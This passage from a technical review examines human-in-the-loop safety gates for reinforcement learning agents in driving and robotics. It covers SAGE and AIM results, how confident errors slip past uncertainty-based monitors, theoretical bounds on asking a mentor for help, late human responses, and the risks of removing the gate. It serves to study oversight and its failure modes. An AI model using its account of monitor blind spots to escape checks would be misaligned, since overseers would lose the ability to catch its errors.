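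$$\tau=\tau_{\max}-\rho\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}).$$

Here $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the prediction error is large compared with recent errors. The expert takes over when $F>\tau$ and keeps control for a short time.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. If the predicted chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, fear is 0.4. On a road that the networks predict well, $\rho$ might be 0.25, which puts the threshold at 0.5, so the policy keeps control. If they predict the road badly, $\rho$ might be 1, and the same fear leads to a request because the threshold is only 0.2.

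The main safety test used 500 short scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers also made adversarial versions, in which other vehicles behave more dangerously, for example by suddenly cutting in. The expert was another trained policy. The table compares SAGE with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, and with FNI-RL, an earlier method that also learns to predict danger. Each figure is the share of runs with a collision, averaged over five training runs.

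| Method | Test scenarios, normal traffic | Test scenarios, adversarial traffic | Training scenarios, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 42.1% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.1% |

The last column shows how finished policies performed in scenarios they had already encountered, so it does not measure harm during training. The tests probably measure the policy alone, since Hu and colleagues describe the updated policy handling adversarial scenarios without the expert, but they do not explicitly say that takeover was off for these figures.

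SAGE has a large advantage in adversarial traffic, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the takeovers, because the researchers never tested SAGE without its gate. Unlike SAC, SAGE also trains on imagined futures and penalises fear while the policy learns. The expert was also trained with standard reinforcement learning. If it collides about as often as the SAC baseline, its demonstrations can hardly explain a fall in the collision rate from 43.8 to 13.2 per cent. The final policy is also far from safe, colliding in about one in eleven test runs even in normal traffic.

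Another experiment measured harm during training more directly. A simulated car drove one long route for 1,000 episodes and then a different route for 500. After the switch, fear and takeovers increased, then declined as the policy adapted. SAGE's collision and red-light violation rates rose less than those of standard reinforcement learning and FNI-RL, and recovered sooner. The published results are curves without totals, so readers cannot tell how many collisions the gate prevented.

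The expert for the second route was a policy that had already trained on that route. Any collisions during the expert's training are not counted in SAGE's results, so some of the harm may just have happened earlier. Collisions in simulation hurt no one, but on a real road the expert would have to be someone who can drive an unfamiliar route safely at the first attempt, as most human drivers can.

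The researchers also tested a small wheeled robot that had to get past fixed and moving obstacles indoors. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger and 58 for a conventional planning program. With only 80 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The robot also moved at less than half a metre per second, which makes timely takeovers much easier than on a road.

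### AIM's deviations and safety cost

One of the two safety measurements Cai and colleagues report for AIM is the deviation ratio, which is how often the agent departs from the expert where the expert steers or brakes hard. AIM's ratio stayed well below those of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger throughout training, and after 5,000 steps it nearly matched that of the human-gated PVP. These results too are reported as curves without numerical values, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

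If the expert is safe, a policy that deviates from it less will probably have fewer accidents. The expert was a network trained with an algorithm that limits safety violations as well as maximising reward, so copying it closely in sharp turns and sudden stops should help. But the evidence is indirect, because the deviation ratio reflects how often the policy errs, not how serious each error is.

A policy with a lower deviation ratio in safety-critical states can still crash more often. For example, suppose two policies each pass through 100 such states. The first deviates from the expert in 20 of them, a ratio of 20 per cent, but always by braking harder than the expert on an empty road, so it never crashes. The second deviates in only 5, a ratio of 5 per cent, but each time it fails to brake for the roadblock and crashes.

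The ratio is also a poor measure of harm during training because, as defined, it counts the agent's deviations even when the expert was driving and the agent's action had no effect. A third measurement scores how well each method's actions match the expert's intentions. It adds little independent support because it uses a Q-function trained with AIM's own loss, so the other methods are scored on the signal that AIM was built around.

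The safety cost, which MetaDrive increases when the car has an accident such as a collision, is a more direct measure. Cai and colleagues measured it on unseen maps with no expert present, so it describes only the trained policy. For the same number of expert-involved steps, AIM had a lower safety cost than every other interactive method. Part of its advantage over the human-gated methods may come from training longer on the same budget. Neither measurement shows how many accidents happened while AIM was learning, or how safe its policy would be with the gate still on.

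### How missed errors add up

The harm that remains with the gate on depends on the share of the policy's errors that the gate catches. Let an episode contain $k$ critical states, let $e$ be the chance that the policy makes a disastrous error in each, and let $d$ be the share of those errors that the gate catches in time for the expert to prevent harm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

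$$P=1-\big(1-e(1-d)\big)^k.$$

If an episode has two critical states and the policy has a 10 per cent chance of error in each, the policy alone fails in $1-0.9^2=19$ per cent of episodes. A gate that catches 90 per cent of the errors reduces the chance of an uncaught error to 1 per cent in each state, so the policy and the human together fail in about 2 per cent of episodes. If the policy is confident in half of its errors and the gate catches only the other half, they fail in about 10 per cent.

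The benefit shrinks quickly as the number of critical states per episode grows. With twenty critical states, 18 per cent of episodes still include a failure even with the gate that catches 90 per cent of errors, almost as many as the unaided policy had with two.

The share $d$ is measured over errors, so it can differ from the detection rate for states. Suppose the car passes through a critical state 1,000 times and makes an error in 100 of those passes. The gate requests a takeover in 900 passes but catches only 50 of the errors, because the policy is most confident where it is wrong. The detection rate for states is 90 per cent, but half of the accidents still happen. Cai and colleagues show a case of this kind, in which the car in front turns suddenly and a takeover is needed, but the variance of an ensemble stays below its threshold.

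Training on the requested demonstrations can make $d$ worse while it makes the policy better. Suppose that 9 of the 10 percentage points of error in each state are errors that the gate catches, and the remaining point is a confident mistake, such as driving into the grey roadblock. The expert demonstrates what to do only where the gate makes a request. If those demonstrations remove two-thirds of the detectable errors and none of the confident ones, the error chance falls from 10 to 4 per cent:

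| | Errors the gate catches | Errors it misses | Failures alone, per episode | Failures with gate and human, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 19% | 2% |
| After training | 3% | 1% | 8% | 2% |

After training, the policy is much safer on its own, but the policy combined with the gate and a human is exactly as dangerous as before. The gate now catches only three-quarters of the errors, because the errors that training removed were ones it could recognise. Real policies generalise to some extent, so the effect should be weaker than in this example. Random requests like ASkDAgger's would reduce it further.

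### Theoretical guarantees from asking for help

Conformal calibration limits how often a gate falsely requests human takeover, but a safety guarantee would have to limit the harm that remains. Two theoretical papers prove limits on this harm, but under assumptions that current gates do not meet.

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an agent receives an input at every step and either acts or asks a mentor, whose action then takes effect. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it causes no catastrophe. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all $T$ steps unharmed. If $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ the action taken, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\mu_t$ the payoff, the agent's regret is

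$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never sees the payoffs. For example, a car that gets home safely gets no signal of how close it came to crashing. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent requests help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

To make this possible, the agent must be able to use what it learned in one situation in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action for a nearby input $x'$ is almost as safe in $x$ as the right one:

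$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $L$ is a constant.

Even so, their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose share of requests falls to zero has a regret that approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others, so the agent can only guess in a section where it has never asked the mentor.

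Small risks from individual mistakes can add up to near-certain catastrophe. In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests, at least 90 per cent of the sections contain no request. The agent guesses wrongly in about half of those, which gives about 450,000 wrong actions. With $L=1$, each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

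The second result is positive and applies if the agent knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. One of the two versions also requires that the inputs not be concentrated on a few points that an adversary picks. The algorithm then does the following at each step.

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, whatever the input. Give less weight to the candidate policies that would have acted differently.
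2. Otherwise, draw a candidate policy according to the weights and look at the action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. If it is close enough, carry out the action.

This is close to what practical gates do. The first step resembles ASkDAgger's random requests, and the third is a novelty test, though one that depends on the proposed action as well as the input. If the mentor had always braked in the blocked lane, holding course there would lead to a request even if the recordings covered that lane well.

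With the other quantities fixed and $n$ numbers in each input, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of requests is at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T$. For a million steps and $n=1$, the powers of $T$ in these bounds are 0.01 for the regret and 100,000 for the requests. For the 259 numbers that describe a state in MetaDrive, they are 0.97 and about 987,000. After a million steps, the guarantee therefore permits near-certain catastrophe and a request at almost every step, although it still holds in the limit. Describing the state with fewer numbers would tighten both bounds, if such a description exists in which similar inputs call for similar actions.

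The definition of regret also leaves out the problem that makes imitation hard, which is that the agent can reach states the mentor would have avoided. It compares the agent with the mentor only on the inputs that the agent meets. If the agent is five metres from the roadblock at full speed, every action has a payoff of 0, including the mentor's. Both products are then 0 and so is the regret, even though the mentor would never have been there. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent that gets only one attempt, and whose actions have irreversible effects on later states, can perform well while asking for help less and less often.

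Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) allow for such effects in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent gets a single run with no resets. The environment and the demonstrator can behave randomly, and their behavior can depend on everything that has happened so far. The main assumption is that the agent starts with a list of candidate policies, possibly infinite, that includes the demonstrator's policy.

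The agent gives each candidate a probability and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. It then considers all the candidates that are still plausible enough, with the threshold set by a parameter $\alpha$. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates assigns to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with probability equal to the remainder.

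Suppose three plausible candidates assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to braking, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to holding course. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability any candidate assigns to it, so it brakes with probability 0.6, holds course with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. In front of the grey roadblock, one plausible candidate that always brakes is enough to reduce the probability of holding course to zero. If every other candidate holds course with probability close to 1, the agent nearly always asks. In an ensemble of five policies that all drive straight on, no policy brakes, so the ensemble's gate makes no request.

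Let $w$ be the probability that the agent gives the true policy at the start. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true policy always remains among the plausible candidates. While it does, the agent never chooses an action by itself that the demonstrator would never choose. Requests also become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, then

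$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator would cause an event only rarely, there is a limit on how likely that event becomes with the agent in control. The limit requires the environment to respond to an action the same way whoever chose it.

These limits are too loose to be of practical use. Suppose there are two actions, the true policy starts with a probability of 0.1, and $\alpha=0.001$, so that the true policy stays plausible with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The limit on requests then allows the agent to make a request at every step for 500 billion steps. Over just 100 steps, the limit on a rare event is uninformative unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is below about $e^{-170{,}000}$.

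The method can perform far better than its proof guarantees. In a toy problem, the agent learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices no longer matched their tastes. It started with about half a million candidate policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 490 times per run, and no client left. However, the candidates included the true policy, as the theory requires.

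Cohen and colleagues name this requirement and the choice of $\alpha$ as the main weaknesses of their results. Nobody can write down a list of policies that is sure to contain a human driver's true policy. Five networks trained on much the same recordings are a very small sample of the policies that would fit those recordings.

A gate with a request budget also can't request help as often as the uncertainty requires. Both theories assume that the mentor's action takes effect in the same step as the request, which is possible for a program but not for a person in a moving car.

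### When the human responds late

A takeover request prevents harm only if the human gains control in time. Suppose a gate recognises 90 per cent of the errors, but the driver responds in time to only 80 per cent of its requests. This prevents 72 per cent of the errors, and in the example with two critical states, failures rise from 2 to 5.5 per cent of episodes. Experiments that use a network as the expert leave out the effect of late responses.

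Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down for the person and acknowledged that their method cannot work for tasks that are fast by nature. They also chose only catastrophes that the player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the player can move the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. But someone who takes over just before the ball goes past cannot save the point, because the decisive mistake may lie hundreds of frames earlier. A fast car also cannot avoid the roadblock at the last moment, so results like those in Pong do not carry over to that case.

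If nobody can respond in time, the system needs something safe to do while it waits. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system could block an unfamiliar action and have a person judge it later. This suits a robot that can pause mid-task, but a moving car has to brake first.

### Removing the gate

Developers may want to switch the gate off once requests become rare. To check what this would do, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the trained Pong agent still attempted a forbidden move while the Blocker was running. The table gives attempts per episode.

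| How the agent chooses actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Even after the agent had mastered the game, it still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes while it continued to learn. Removing randomness helped only if learning also stopped. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while training on new data that doesn't require that skill. During continued training, the policy's probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

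A person protected other agents at first, and afterwards these agents received only penalties for catastrophes. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games.

Imitation learning has some protection against forgetting if it keeps the old demonstrations in the training set, as DAgger does. Freezing the policy before removing the gate also helps, but a frozen policy cannot adapt to a new route. If the policy has to keep learning, there is a strong case for keeping the gate. Both theoretical methods described above keep the gate permanently and only use it less often.

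Counting blocked actions helps estimate how dangerous the policy would be alone, without requiring extra accidents. If the gate blocks 12 disastrous actions in 1,000 episodes and one gets through, the policy alone would probably have failed in about 1.3 per cent of episodes. The estimate is too high if some blocked actions were harmless, so someone has to check them, ideally by replaying them in simulation.

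A direct test of the policy alone takes many runs if accidents are rare. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a crash. Cai and colleagues tested each trained policy in 50 runs.
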